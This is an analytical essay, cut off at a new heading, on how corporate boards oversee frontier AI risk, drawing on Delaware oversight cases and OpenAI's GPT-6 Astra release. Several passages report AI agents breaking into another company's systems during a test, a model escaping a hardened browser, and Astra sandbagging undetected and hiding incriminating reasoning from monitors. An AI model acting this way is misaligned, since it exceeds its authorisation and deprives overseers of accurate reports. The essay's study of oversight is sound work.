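# Board oversight of frontier AI risk: what directors can see of model capabilities and incidents

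## Boards, committees and frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers train AI models at or near the highest level of general capability. They include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Each has a board of directors, which is legally responsible for overseeing the company and for appointing and removing its chief executive. Board oversight of frontier AI risk covers severe harm that people could cause by misusing a model, such as breaking into well-defended computer systems, and severe harm that a model might cause without being asked to. Directors run almost none of the tests on the models themselves, and most of what they know comes from the executives they oversee.

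### What a board does

Anthropic, like many large American companies, is a Delaware corporation, so Delaware law defines its directors' job. The Delaware Code's *Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers* requires a corporation's business to be "managed by or under the direction of a board of directors". In a large company, the board mostly directs management, which consists of the chief executive and the other officers and runs the company from day to day. The board chooses the chief executive, approves the biggest decisions and monitors how the company is doing.

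Directors owe the company and its stockholders a duty of loyalty (not to serve themselves at the company's expense) and a duty of care (to inform themselves before they decide). Courts generally defer to the decisions of directors who meet both duties, a principle the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* calls the business judgment rule. Directors also owe a duty of oversight, which requires them to try in good faith to maintain a reporting system and respond to its warnings.

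A board acts as a group. Unless a company's own rules differ, a majority of directors must attend for a meeting to count, and a majority of those present decides. A single worried director can therefore speak and vote, but has no authority to order another round of tests or stop a launch.

Boards have long agendas, so they delegate particular areas to committees of a few directors, or sometimes only one, who usually work under a written charter. Delaware law allows a board to give a committee nearly all of its own powers. The main exceptions are changing the bylaws and approving matters that the law reserves for a stockholder vote. A board could therefore give a safety committee the power to block a model's release. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), for instance, shares authority with the full board to delay a release. Once a committee takes over a subject, however, the other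 directors hear about it mostly through the committee.

An independent director is one who is not an executive and has no disqualifying tie to the company. Executives often sit on boards too, and they know the business best, but a board made up of executives would be judging its own work. At Anthropic, Dario Amodei is both chief executive and a director, and his sister Daniela Amodei is president and chairs the board. *Who controls powerful AI?*, by KSL, identifies the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings as the lead independent director. It also reports that Anthropic has used a Nasdaq exemption to put Daniela Amodei on its committee for nominating directors. Nasdaq normally expects a listed company's nominating committee to be independent, but it exempts "controlled companies", and Anthropic qualifies because the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elects a majority of its directors.

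A director can be independent, with no conflicts of interest, and still not know enough to tell a good capability test from a poor one.

### Public benefit corporations

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must promote a public benefit named in its founding certificate. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives that benefit as the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The Delaware Code's *Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors of such a company to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the stated public benefit.

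A decision to hold back a profitable model shows how a public benefit corporation differs from an ordinary one. An ordinary board's task is to maximise long-term value for stockholders, and it may consider everyone else only as a means to that end. It can therefore hold the model back if it believes a disaster would ruin the company. A public benefit board can do so to protect the people the model might hurt, even when it expects stockholders to lose by the delay. The Delaware Court of Chancery confirmed the general point in July 2026, when it held that directors of a public benefit corporation need not simply seek the best price even in a sale of the company. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco) describes the decision as the first on these directors' duties.

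The public benefit corporation form widens the range of interests directors may consider, but does much less to make them weigh those interests well. Directors owe no duty to the public or to the people affected, so someone harmed by a model cannot sue under the balancing rule. Only stockholders can, and they must hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At the $1.5 trillion valuation that KSL reported for Anthropic's planned listing, 2% would be worth $30 billion, so going public would make it much easier for stockholders to qualify to sue. The company must also report to stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but the board chooses the objectives and measures, and the report need not be public unless the company's own rules require it.

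Directors who do balance the three interests get strong protection. The law treats their decision as proper if it was disinterested and informed, and if a person of sound judgment could approve it. Greco and Guarnera (2026), in *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*, advise boards to inform themselves about each interest and to record in the minutes that they did. This advice is demanding for an AI developer, because directors must know something about what a model can do to be informed about the interests of those it might affect.

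### What there is to know about a model

Most of that knowledge starts with capability tests. Testers give a model problems in a dangerous field and measure how many it solves, or experts work with it for days to find out what it can do. For example, OpenAI measures hacking ability by asking a model to turn known software flaws into working attacks.

A safety framework sets out what should follow from a model's test scores. It is a developer's own written rules on which capabilities it tests for, what safeguards they trigger and who decides. OpenAI's main one is called the Preparedness Framework. As *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains, it tracks three fields: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each field has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". A model at "High" could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI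 must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model at "Critical" could open new routes to severe harm, and it also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release it.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards, and OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations. The SSC "provides oversight of these decisions", wording that doesn't specify whether directors review decisions before or after they take effect.

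Such rules can change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a new version of the framework was on the way. In May OpenAI (2026) also published a companion document to match new legal requirements in California and the European Union. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. A director who asks whether a model is "over the line" therefore also has to ask which document, and which version of it, sets that line.

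The best-known record of a model's tests and safeguards is the system card, a public document that the developer usually releases with the product. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company, can begin well before then, and staff may give the model access to code and systems that no customer would give it. Incidents, events in which a model or its safeguards caused harm or a model acted outside its authorisation, can happen at any stage, including during testing.

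Outside evaluators have recently become another source of information. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes November 2026 agreements that give Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire access to OpenAI's internal models, data and staff discussions. Their findings could be very useful to directors, though Goodfire's work, for one, is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

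### One model from training to release

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and published more than usual about the process that led to the release. The company divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published after the Astra release, the resulting determinations "may be" reviewed with the Safety Advisory Group and overseen by the SSC. This wording leaves it unclear whether directors will be involved in a given determination.

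In the research stage, a model trains and takes tests in sandboxes, isolated computer environments that limit what it can reach. OpenAI relies on isolation and monitoring at this stage because it does not yet know how well the model will follow instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cyber test broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Astra was not involved, but OpenAI stopped some frontier training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks to strengthen the isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger runs for future versions of Astra until new requirements were in place, and restarted the largest on August 28. A director could learn about both the halt and the restart. The restart is arguably more informative, because someone had to decide that the new protections were good enough.

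There may be no document written for a director to read at that point. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published that September, argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run (training in which a model practises tasks and its successes shape its later behaviour). The documentation would be based on the safety case, the evidence-based argument about risk used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration, but if it becomes routine, directors will have something to read while a model is still in training.

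OpenAI reached its capability finding for Astra in two steps. It first judged that the model might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity and slowed the release to add testing, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI said that the model did reach it. Astra had scored 100% on a public test of exploit development. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had come to light more recently. Astra did far better on that test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Working with experts, Astra also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. The provisional finding was probably more useful to a director than the final one, because there were still several weeks to ask questions.

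Before employees could use Astra for their own work, it had to pass what OpenAI calls a blocking alignment evaluation. This evaluation tests whether the model stays within its instructions, and a failure can stop internal deployment. A director could ask for the result and whether anyone has ever overridden such a result.

By the time of the release decision, the main question had shifted from what Astra could do to whether its safeguards would hold. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden requests in tests built to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company restricted the most advanced cyber uses to a small group of testers and promised fuller results in the system card, which appeared on September 3, the day of the launch. A director who relied on public documents would therefore have seen the full evidence for the release too late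 to influence it.

Oversight can continue after that. OpenAI monitors Astra's tool use for unauthorised behaviour, and it said in *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) that the SSC would receive reports on models after launch. Neither of OpenAI's two public posts about Astra's safety that September mentions the board.

### The information problem

Independent directors are part-time. One of the two members of Anthropic's safety and risk committee, Vas Narasimhan, runs the drug company Novartis. Zico Kolter headed a university department when OpenAI named him chair of the SSC in 2024. Such directors cannot read test logs every week, and the law does not expect them to. Delaware protects directors who rely in good faith on officers' reports, and H2O's *DGCL § 141(e) Reliance* (2023), a teaching note, adds that nobody can expect them to verify every detail. They still have to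 stay alert, and Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*, a law firm's guide, says their reliance must be "eyes open".

So someone has to select and condense the information directors receive, and management usually does this. Under OpenAI's 2024 arrangement, company leadership briefs the Safety and Security Committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. Leadership also approves or rejects the safeguards. The committee therefore hears about the decisions it oversees mainly from the people who made them, although it was also to have regular contact with the safety and security teams. The rest of the board gets periodic briefings, which are presumably shorter.

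Even an honest briefing can leave directors unaware of a risk because of what it emphasises. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra reports that, in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, the model drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. It also reports that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information in its written reasoning, and that when testers told it to underperform on purpose, it could do so without detection. Fewer flags could therefore mean that the model misbehaves less or that monitors detect less of its misbehaviour. OpenAI thinks the improvement is real, has other tests that support this, and published both the flag counts and the monitoring results. But a board briefing with room for only one line on alignment would most naturally report the drop in flags, and directors who had never heard of the monitoring results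 would have no reason to ask about them.

Directors can demand more information at any time, but it is hard for them to know what to ask for, because a good summary gives few clues about what it leaves out. Executives who want to launch on time may also sincerely believe that the reassuring results are more important.

People disagree about how far to rely on boards to oversee frontier AI risk. Some think management's reports are enough if directors read them critically and follow up on warnings. Others think directors need their own sources, such as outside evaluators who answer to them or an internal audit unit, which checks the company's controls and reports to the board as well as to management. A third group thinks the main safeguard must be outside the company, with regulators and others whom management does not brief or pay, and that the board is at best a useful addition. The three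 groups disagree about what information reaches directors and how early, which committee receives it, and whether its members have the time and expertise to use it. They also disagree about whether directors who saw a problem could hold back a model that the chief executive wanted to release.

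## The case for relying on management's reports

People who favour relying on management's reports start from a division of labour between managers and directors. Managers run the tests, see how a model behaves and answer for the result. Directors appoint the managers, check that a sound reporting system gives them the important facts, and ask questions about what they read. On this view, a board that repeats the technical work is doing the managers' job less well than the managers would.

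For example, OpenAI's staff used newer software flaws to build a replacement for the public cyber test of GPT-6 Astra. A part-time director could not have built that test. A director with no technical training could still have asked how anyone knew that Astra hadn't already seen the answers to the public test, but the people who ran the tests were best placed to reply.

Management can also act faster than the board. When a model breaks out of its test environment, someone has to decide quickly what to shut down, and a board can't make decisions without a quorum.

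Redoing management's analysis could also blur responsibility for it. Suppose a committee of directors redoes the analysis behind a finding that a model is below a capability threshold, and agrees with the finding. If it turns out to be wrong, the executives can point to the directors' approval, and the directors are badly placed to investigate because they would be investigating themselves.

Delaware judges have made versions of this argument since the 1990s. In the 1996 *Caremark* decision on directors' duty of oversight, William Allen wrote that good faith could not require directors to have detailed information about every part of a business, because large modern companies could not work that way. Chief Justice Leo Strine quoted that passage with approval in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). In *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund v. Bingle* (2022), a Delaware Court of Chancery decision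 about the software company SolarWinds, Vice Chancellor Glasscock quoted an earlier warning that courts can almost never tell in hindsight whether directors evaluated a risk properly. He added that board committees have to use their own business judgment about what to discuss and what to pass on to the full board.

OpenAI's split between leadership, which decides on safeguards, and the SSC, which oversees, follows the same logic.

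### The two routes to liability

Caremark, a health-care company, paid about $250 million after federal charges over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Stockholders sued the directors for letting it happen. As far as Allen could tell, experts had told the board that its practices were contestable but lawful, and the directors had reasonably believed them. He thought the claim was weak and approved a modest settlement.

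His account of the duty remained influential after the case. A board must judge in good faith that the company's reporting system is designed well enough to give directors the right information in time. How much detail the system should provide is a business judgment. Directors are liable only for a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight, such as making no attempt to have a reporting system.

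The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this test in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). A bank had paid $50 million in fines because employees failed to comply with the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires banks to report suspicious transactions. Its directors had approved compliance policies, assigned staff to carry them out and received periodic reports from those staff. As the law firm Mayer Brown (2019) explains, no red flags had alerted the board to any wrongdoing. The claim against the directors failed, even though employees may have failed to report problems to them.

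Under *Stone*, stockholders can bring two kinds of claim to hold directors liable. In a no-system claim, they argue that the directors never tried to set up a reporting system for the risk. In a red-flag claim, they argue that a system existed but the directors knowingly ignored its warnings or stopped monitoring it. Either way, they must show bad faith, which roughly means that the directors knew they were not doing their job.

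Most large Delaware companies have charters that protect directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care, even through gross negligence. A charter cannot protect them from claims of disloyalty, and Delaware courts treat bad-faith oversight as disloyal. Directors therefore usually pay damages for poor oversight only if they acted in bad faith.

Procedural rules make these claims even harder to pursue. The claim belongs to the company, so the board would normally decide whether to sue. Stockholders can sue on the company's behalf without first asking the board only if they show, with specific facts, that the board could not decide impartially. They usually do this by arguing that at least half of the directors face a substantial likelihood of liability. Judges decided *Stone* and the later cases described here at this early stage, taking the stockholders' factual allegations as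 true. Surviving this stage allowed stockholders to gather evidence but did not establish that the directors had acted in bad faith.

### Blue Bell and Boeing

*Marchand* concerned Blue Bell, a Texas ice-cream maker whose products killed three people in a listeria outbreak in 2015. Inspectors had found problems at its plants since 2009. Management received five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014. According to the complaint, none of this reached the board.

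Strine compared the test results with the board's minutes. In January 2014 an outside laboratory twice reported positive listeria results for the Oklahoma plant, and the board met five days after the second report without discussing them. In April the directors heard briefly about plant operations and about a good report from the Texas environmental regulator. In September they heard that a sanitation audit had gone well. In February 2015 they met on the day the company took swabs at its Texas plant, which tested positive, and again nobody mentioned listeria. They first discussed the outbreak six days later, after a recall had begun.

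The lower court had dismissed the claim because it thought the stockholder was complaining only that Blue Bell's controls had worked badly, which is not enough for such a claim. The Supreme Court reversed because there was apparently no board-level system for monitoring food safety. The board had no food safety committee, no regular time to discuss the subject, and no rule requiring management to bring it safety reports.

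The directors replied that regulators inspected the plants, that the company had safety manuals and commissioned audits, and that management regularly briefed them on operations. Strine answered that the inspections and manuals showed only what management was doing. He added that management discusses operations at nearly every board meeting of every company, so the duty would mean nothing if such briefings were enough.

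Blue Bell's management told the directors about a good audit but left out bad test results. This weakens the case for simply trusting management's reports. A defence of ordinary oversight therefore has to include a rule about what managers must report, whether or not they think it is important.

Boeing's board faced both kinds of claim after two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019. The D&O Diary's *Del. Court Substantially Denies Boeing Duty of Oversight Claim Dismissal Motion* (2021) reports that the court found stockholders had adequately alleged that the board had no mechanism for overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored red flags between the two. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, place the decision in a series of product-safety cases in which independent directors faced possible personal liability.

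Media reports about the crashes were among the red flags in a Caremark case against an airplane manufacturer, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims Against Airplane Manufacturer’s* (2021). So a red flag can come from outside management, which matters for AI developers because their incidents often make the news. A director who reads about an incident and waits for management to raise it may already have seen a red flag.

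The Boeing case ended without a trial verdict when the board agreed to a $237.5 million settlement, according to JD Supra's *Boeing's Board Agrees to $237.5 Million*. The stockholders had sued on Boeing's behalf, so the settlement was meant to compensate the company, not the families of the people who died.

### Marriott and SolarWinds

Marriott's directors heard much more. The hotel company bought a competitor, Starwood, in September 2016, and two years later discovered that intruders had been in Starwood's guest reservation system since July 2014. Marriott said the breach had exposed the personal information of about 500 million guests.

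Before the purchase the board had ranked cybersecurity as Marriott's top risk, but it ordered no specific cyber checks on Starwood. It also didn't learn that malware had infected payment systems at 54 Starwood hotels. Afterwards the reports became frequent, as the Delaware Court of Chancery set out in its 2021 decision:

- In February 2017 the head of internal audit told the audit committee that the company's plan for responding to incidents was out of date. Two days later, the chief information officer told the full board that Starwood had not required some important protections for card data.
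- In February 2018 the board heard that Starwood's systems should meet Marriott's standards by September 2019.
- In August 2018 it heard about four security events involving old Starwood systems.
- On September 17, 2018, investigators found malware on a Starwood system. The chief executive learned of it that day and told the board the next.

The no-system claim failed easily because directors and the audit committee had received regular briefings and the company had used outside consultants and auditors. The red-flag claim failed because the warnings concerned weak security, not lawbreaking, and management had told the board of plans to fix the weaknesses. The claim about the missing checks before the purchase came too late, more than three years after the events.

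SolarWinds was a much closer case. Hackers hid malicious code in updates to its Orion software, which had access to customers' systems, and the company said the attack affected up to 18,000 clients. The board had assigned cybersecurity to two committees. Management briefed one of them in February 2019, reporting that the company had used its incident response process 94 times in 2018. A follow-up planned for January 2020 never happened. According to the complaint, the full board never discussed cybersecurity in the 26 months between the company's stock-market listing and the attack.

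The company also used the password "solarwinds123", which could have compromised its security. An outsider told the IT team about it in November 2019, but nothing in the complaint suggested that anyone told the directors.

The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the claim anyway. The committees were real and one had discussed the subject, so there was at least a minimal reporting system. The directors had never heard of the password, so they could not have acted in bad faith about it. Glasscock thought the committees' conduct looked "far from ideal", but he attributed it to carelessness, and the company's charter protected the directors from liability for that.

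The facts of Blue Bell and SolarWinds are more alike than their outcomes. Both boards went for long periods without hearing about a risk that could ruin the company. But SolarWinds's directors had two committees with cybersecurity in their charters and one documented briefing, which was enough to make an inference of bad faith unreasonable.

### Breaking the law and taking a business risk

Another difference is that Blue Bell had to comply with food-safety law, whereas no one had credibly alleged that SolarWinds broke any law. Under Delaware case law, directors may decide how much a company spends on preventing crimes against itself, just as they may decide whether to build a factory, but they may not let the company break the law.

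Glasscock could imagine an extreme case in which directors were liable for bad-faith oversight of business risk alone, but no Delaware court had yet imposed liability on that basis. The British data regulator fined Marriott £18.4 million over the breach, but a legal violation was not enough by itself to make the directors liable, and the complaint gave no specific facts suggesting that they had knowingly allowed one. Starwood's failure to follow card-industry security standards didn't count as lawbreaking, because card companies impose those standards by contract.

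The distinction has odd consequences for AI developers. If a customer uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the developer would argue that it is in the position of SolarWinds or Marriott, because a third party committed the crime, and that the strength of its safeguards was a business judgment. If the company's own agents break into someone else's systems, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, that argument is much weaker, since the company is no longer the victim. Whether it has broken the law would depend on the statute and on what people at the company knew or intended.

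A safety framework can also move a decision from one category to the other. When a framework is voluntary, failing to follow it looks like Starwood's failure to follow the card-industry standards. If a statute requires the developer to follow its published framework, the same failure could break the law. A director of OpenAI, which has a separate framework for its legal requirements, therefore needs to know which of the company's promises are legally binding.

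### What would satisfy a court

Jessica Lewis, a partner at the law firm WilmerHale, said on the firm's podcast that Delaware courts had not yet addressed an oversight claim about AI. Her colleague Josh Geltzer said that developers deciding whether to release a model have little clear case law or statute to guide them. According to an article on Mondaq about companies that use AI, directors have no settled baseline for overseeing AI comparable to the one for audit committees of public companies, which must have charters and independent members.

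Still, a court would probably regard model safety as "mission critical" for a company that earns nearly all its revenue from frontier models. Strine called food safety mission critical at Blue Bell because the company depended on customers' confidence that its ice cream was safe to eat. Glasscock said the same of cybersecurity at online software companies, which have access to their customers' information. Many businesses now give AI agents the same kind of access. The argument is stronger for Anthropic, because its charter makes responsible AI development part of its purpose. It is weaker for a company like Google, which has many other businesses, though a court could easily treat severe harm from a model as a central risk there too.

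Calling a risk "mission critical" does little to settle whether directors are liable. SolarWinds's directors won even though the court accepted that cybersecurity was mission critical to the company. The label mainly makes it harder for directors to explain why they had no reporting system.

To be safe against a no-system claim, a frontier developer's board could keep a record that includes:

- a committee charter that names model safety, and a fixed schedule for discussing it;
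- a written rule that management must report certain events, such as a model reaching a capability threshold, a failed evaluation that should have blocked deployment, or a serious incident;
- minutes that list the papers directors received, the questions they asked and what management later told them in reply;
- any reports that outside reviewers gave the board.

This goes beyond what the courts have demanded. Strine observed that directors usually win when they can point to a relevant committee, a regular reporting protocol or the use of outside monitors. OpenAI's 2024 arrangements included a dedicated committee and leadership briefings on major releases. If the company followed them, they would almost certainly defeat a claim that the board had no oversight system.

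A red-flag claim would depend on particular warnings. In August, OpenAI provisionally judged that Astra might reach the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. If directors heard this, asked what additional tests and safeguards management planned, and recorded the answer, they would be in a stronger position than Marriott's directors were. If the minutes of some developer's safety committee instead showed that a model had failed a blocking evaluation, that staff had used it anyway, and that the directors had asked nothing, stockholders would have a real red flag. They would probably still struggle to win unless the deployment also broke the law and the directors knew it.

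### How stockholders find out what directors saw

Board papers are private, so a stockholder who suspects poor oversight needs a way to see them before suing. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law gives stockholders a right to inspect certain company books and records if they have a proper purpose, such as investigating wrongdoing.

The Blue Bell claim depended on this right, which the stockholder used to obtain board records and show that the minutes omitted food safety. Such omissions can hurt directors, so *Weil Gotshal Discusses Boeing Decision and Board Oversight of Product Safety Risks* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) advises boards to document their oversight in a form the company can produce when stockholders ask.

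Records can also protect directors. Marriott gave a stockholder roughly 3,000 pages of board-level documents on cybersecurity, and the Delaware Court of Chancery relied on them to conclude that the reporting system had worked. The stockholder sued nearly 11 months after demanding records, and the court held that the demand alone had not paused the time limit for suing. In the SolarWinds case, the company failed to produce minutes that appeared to show a second committee discussion of cybersecurity, and they surfaced only after the stockholders had sued.

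In March 2025 Delaware narrowed stockholders' right to inspect a company's books and records by defining which ones they may ordinarily see. The list includes minutes of board and committee meetings, and materials given to directors in connection with board or committee actions. It leaves out most emails and internal management papers, which courts had sometimes ordered companies to hand over. A stockholder who wants such records must now show a compelling need and prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that specific documents are essential. If a company has no minutes, a court can order it to produce the nearest equivalent.

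The phrase "in connection with actions" could limit what stockholders learn about safety oversight, because a committee that hears a briefing on a model's capabilities often doesn't vote on anything. The company could then argue that the slides are outside the list, and the stockholder would see only minutes saying that a discussion took place.

The narrower inspection right also makes it harder for stockholders to repeat the comparison that succeeded against Blue Bell, between what managers knew and what directors heard. Stockholders in an AI developer can find some evidence of what managers knew in system cards and published incident reports, and then ask for the minutes from the same weeks. Investors in OpenAI's for-profit company might also have to show that the SSC's papers are company records, because the committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with no stockholders.

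### How much the low bar matters

The obvious objection is that avoiding liability is a very low standard. Strine said his court was examining only whether the directors had tried to create a system, not how effective it was. He also acknowledged that the duty may require less than some scholars wish, citing John Armour, Jeffrey Gordon and Hillary Sale among others. SolarWinds's directors met the standard with one committee briefing in 26 months.

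The standard also gives directors little reason to look for bad news. They can be liable for ignoring a warning that reached them, but if the company has some reporting system, they are rarely liable for one that didn't. Strine mentions an earlier case in which management deliberately hid the backdating of stock options from the audit committee, and the court dismissed the claim against the directors. That seems fair to the directors, but it does little to protect the public if management hides the fact that a model can help someone build a weapon.

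Defenders of ordinary oversight reply that courts deliberately require little of directors. In these cases, courts decide when an individual should pay damages for a disaster that someone else caused, and judges who know the outcome are likely to overestimate how visible the danger was. A board that relies on management's reports can still do more than courts require by demanding better reports, questioning them closely and replacing a chief executive who withholds them.

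I think this reply succeeds as a defence of the liability rule, but it means the directors' victories in court do little to support relying on management's reports. The facts of the cases are more informative. At Blue Bell, managers knew about the danger and did not tell the board. Directors can reduce that risk by requiring managers to report specified results, good or bad. At Marriott, management told the board about the malware within a day of finding it, but intruders had been in the system throughout the two years Marriott had owned it. Better reporting could not have revealed a breach that managers had not found, nor could it reveal a dangerous capability that a developer's own tests had missed.

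## The case for giving directors their own sources of information

People who want directors to have their own sources of information agree that managers should run the tests and make most of the decisions, but they don't want the board to hear about this work only from those managers. A rule about what managers must report would help if managers left out bad results, as Blue Bell's did, but not if their tests were poor. So, on this view, someone who doesn't answer to the managers has to check their work and tell the board what they find.

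### Schuett's argument for internal audit

Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, develops this argument in detail in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). He starts by noting that part-time directors depend on executives for information, and that executives may tell the board only what they think it wants to hear.

That is true of any large company, but his other premises are about AI. Dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, and developers cannot test for all of them. Many of the risks have no precedent, so there is little past data for estimating them, and the methods for assessing them are much less sophisticated than those in aviation or nuclear power. Some of a developer's methods will therefore be flawed, and Schuett thinks some flaws will probably go unnoticed unless someone deliberately looks for them.

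Schuett would give that job to an internal audit team, which is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. People who write about AI also use "internal audit" for any check that a company runs on its own models, such as a safety team's tests before a release. An internal auditor in Schuett's sense would examine those tests, among other things.

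If the safety team finds that a model is below a capability threshold, an auditor could ask how the team chose which capabilities to test, and whether other developers test for any that the team missed. The auditor could also sit in on the meeting where researchers interpret the scores, because people who built a model and want to ship it may play down a worrying result. With enough technical skill, the auditor could check whether the model was underperforming on purpose, which GPT-6 Astra could do undetected when testers told it to.

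The same team could check whether the company follows its safety framework. Pausing a model is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are adequate, and they may comply only on paper. Schuett suggests that auditors check for this by attending meetings, interviewing staff and reading documents.

Schuett's cautionary example is OpenAI in November 2023, when the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and some of the directors then had to resign. They reportedly felt Altman had withheld important information from them. Schuett admits it is hard to tell whether internal audit would have changed anything. An audit team examines how a company manages risk, and a dispute about a chief executive's candour could easily fall outside its scope.

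### The three lines

Most listed companies organise risk management using the Three Lines Model, formerly called the three lines of defence. The first line is the operating teams, which make and sell the product and are ultimately responsible for managing its risks. The second line is the risk function, which gives those teams expert help and also monitors and challenges them. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. Outside auditors and regulators are more independent than any of the three lines.

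At a frontier AI developer, the researchers who train a model and the product teams that release it would be the first line of defense. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which recommends safeguards to the company's leadership, is roughly a second line.

The second and third lines give directors different kinds of information. A chief risk officer, who heads the risk function, might report that a model is below the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. The head of internal audit might add that the testers never gave the model the hacking tools a real attacker would use. A director who heard only the first report would have little idea how far to trust it.

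Few developers have committed to such an arrangement in writing. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against risk management practices from AI and other high-risk industries. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%. Anthropic scored 75%, while G42, Cohere and Microsoft each scored 25% for mentioning a similar role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve scored 0% on internal audit.

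These scores measure what companies wrote in their frameworks, so a developer that has an audit team but didn't mention it there would score zero. But the results suggest that most developers could easily promise more. The median score for overall risk governance was 20%, while a company that combined the best practices found across the twelve would have scored 75%. That gap was wider than in any other area, perhaps because companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while methods for analysing AI risk are still being developed.

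### Risk officers and the evidence from banks

A chief risk officer can see whatever the risk teams see, and so is better informed than an auditor, but is less independent because the chief executive usually appoints them. Banks try to reduce this dependence with a second reporting line. The US Federal Reserve requires the chief risk officer of a large bank holding company (a company that owns banks) to report to the chief executive and to the board's risk committee. A risk officer who loses an argument with the chief executive can then take it to directors as a normal part of the job.

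Banks are also a good place to look for evidence that independent risk functions work, because the 2007–2009 financial crisis hit many banks with differently organised risk functions at once. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Ellul and Yerramilli (2013) built an index of how strong and independent the risk function was at more than 70 large US bank holding companies between 1995 and 2010. A company scored higher if it had a chief risk officer, if that person was an executive and among the five best-paid, and if their pay was high relative to the chief executive's. An active board risk committee with experienced members also raised the score.

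They compared the index with several outcomes, including tail risk, which they measured as the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies with higher scores before the crisis had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and better returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year also went with lower tail risk in the next.

The index combines pay, seniority and committee activity, so it cannot show whether access to the board matters by itself. Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) examined this more directly in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis* and found that banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board rather than to the chief executive had smaller share price losses in the crisis. More conventional governance features, such as board independence, mostly had no significant relationship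 with performance or were associated with worse results.

Neither study shows that the risk officers caused the difference. A bank that was already cautious might both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky mortgages. The dangers banks faced were also more familiar than many that AI developers face. A bank's risk officer could measure its mortgage holdings and argue that they were too large, whereas a developer's risk officer may not know that a dangerous capability exists. The evidence supports giving a risk officer high status and direct access to directors, but it is much less informative about whether that person would discover a new kind of danger.

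### Evaluators from outside the company

When management hires an outside evaluator, it normally chooses the evaluator, decides with them what they may see and receives the findings. A board committee could instead choose the evaluator, agree on their access, approve the questions and receive the report no later than management does. Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on outside experts, as it does when they rely on officers, provided the company chose the experts with reasonable care.

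An evaluator who answers to directors still needs access to models, logs and computing power, which management controls. The contract therefore has to list the access the evaluator will get, and should require the evaluator to tell the committee if anyone refuses it. Directors can then ask management why it refused to allow a test, even if they lack the expertise to judge the test's results.

Embedded evaluators would work inside the company, where they could see much more than someone who tests a finished model for a few weeks. In September 2026 Dario Amodei proposed them in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* and committed Anthropic to them. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged OpenAI would do the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing as confirming that the company will have embedded evaluators even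 if other companies don't, but will take the other steps in Amodei's essay only if the whole industry does.

OpenAI's November agreements with four outside firms offer some of this deeper access. An evaluator with that access might learn about a near miss that never appeared in a report.

How useful an evaluator is to directors depends largely on what the evaluator may do after finding a problem. An evaluator who works beside the safety team every day will naturally raise a concern with that team, and needs the company's goodwill to stay. The agreement could name a committee of directors as a contact and let the evaluator write to it without management's permission. Without those terms, management gets a useful second opinion, but directors hear about it only if management tells them.

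### Disclosures by staff

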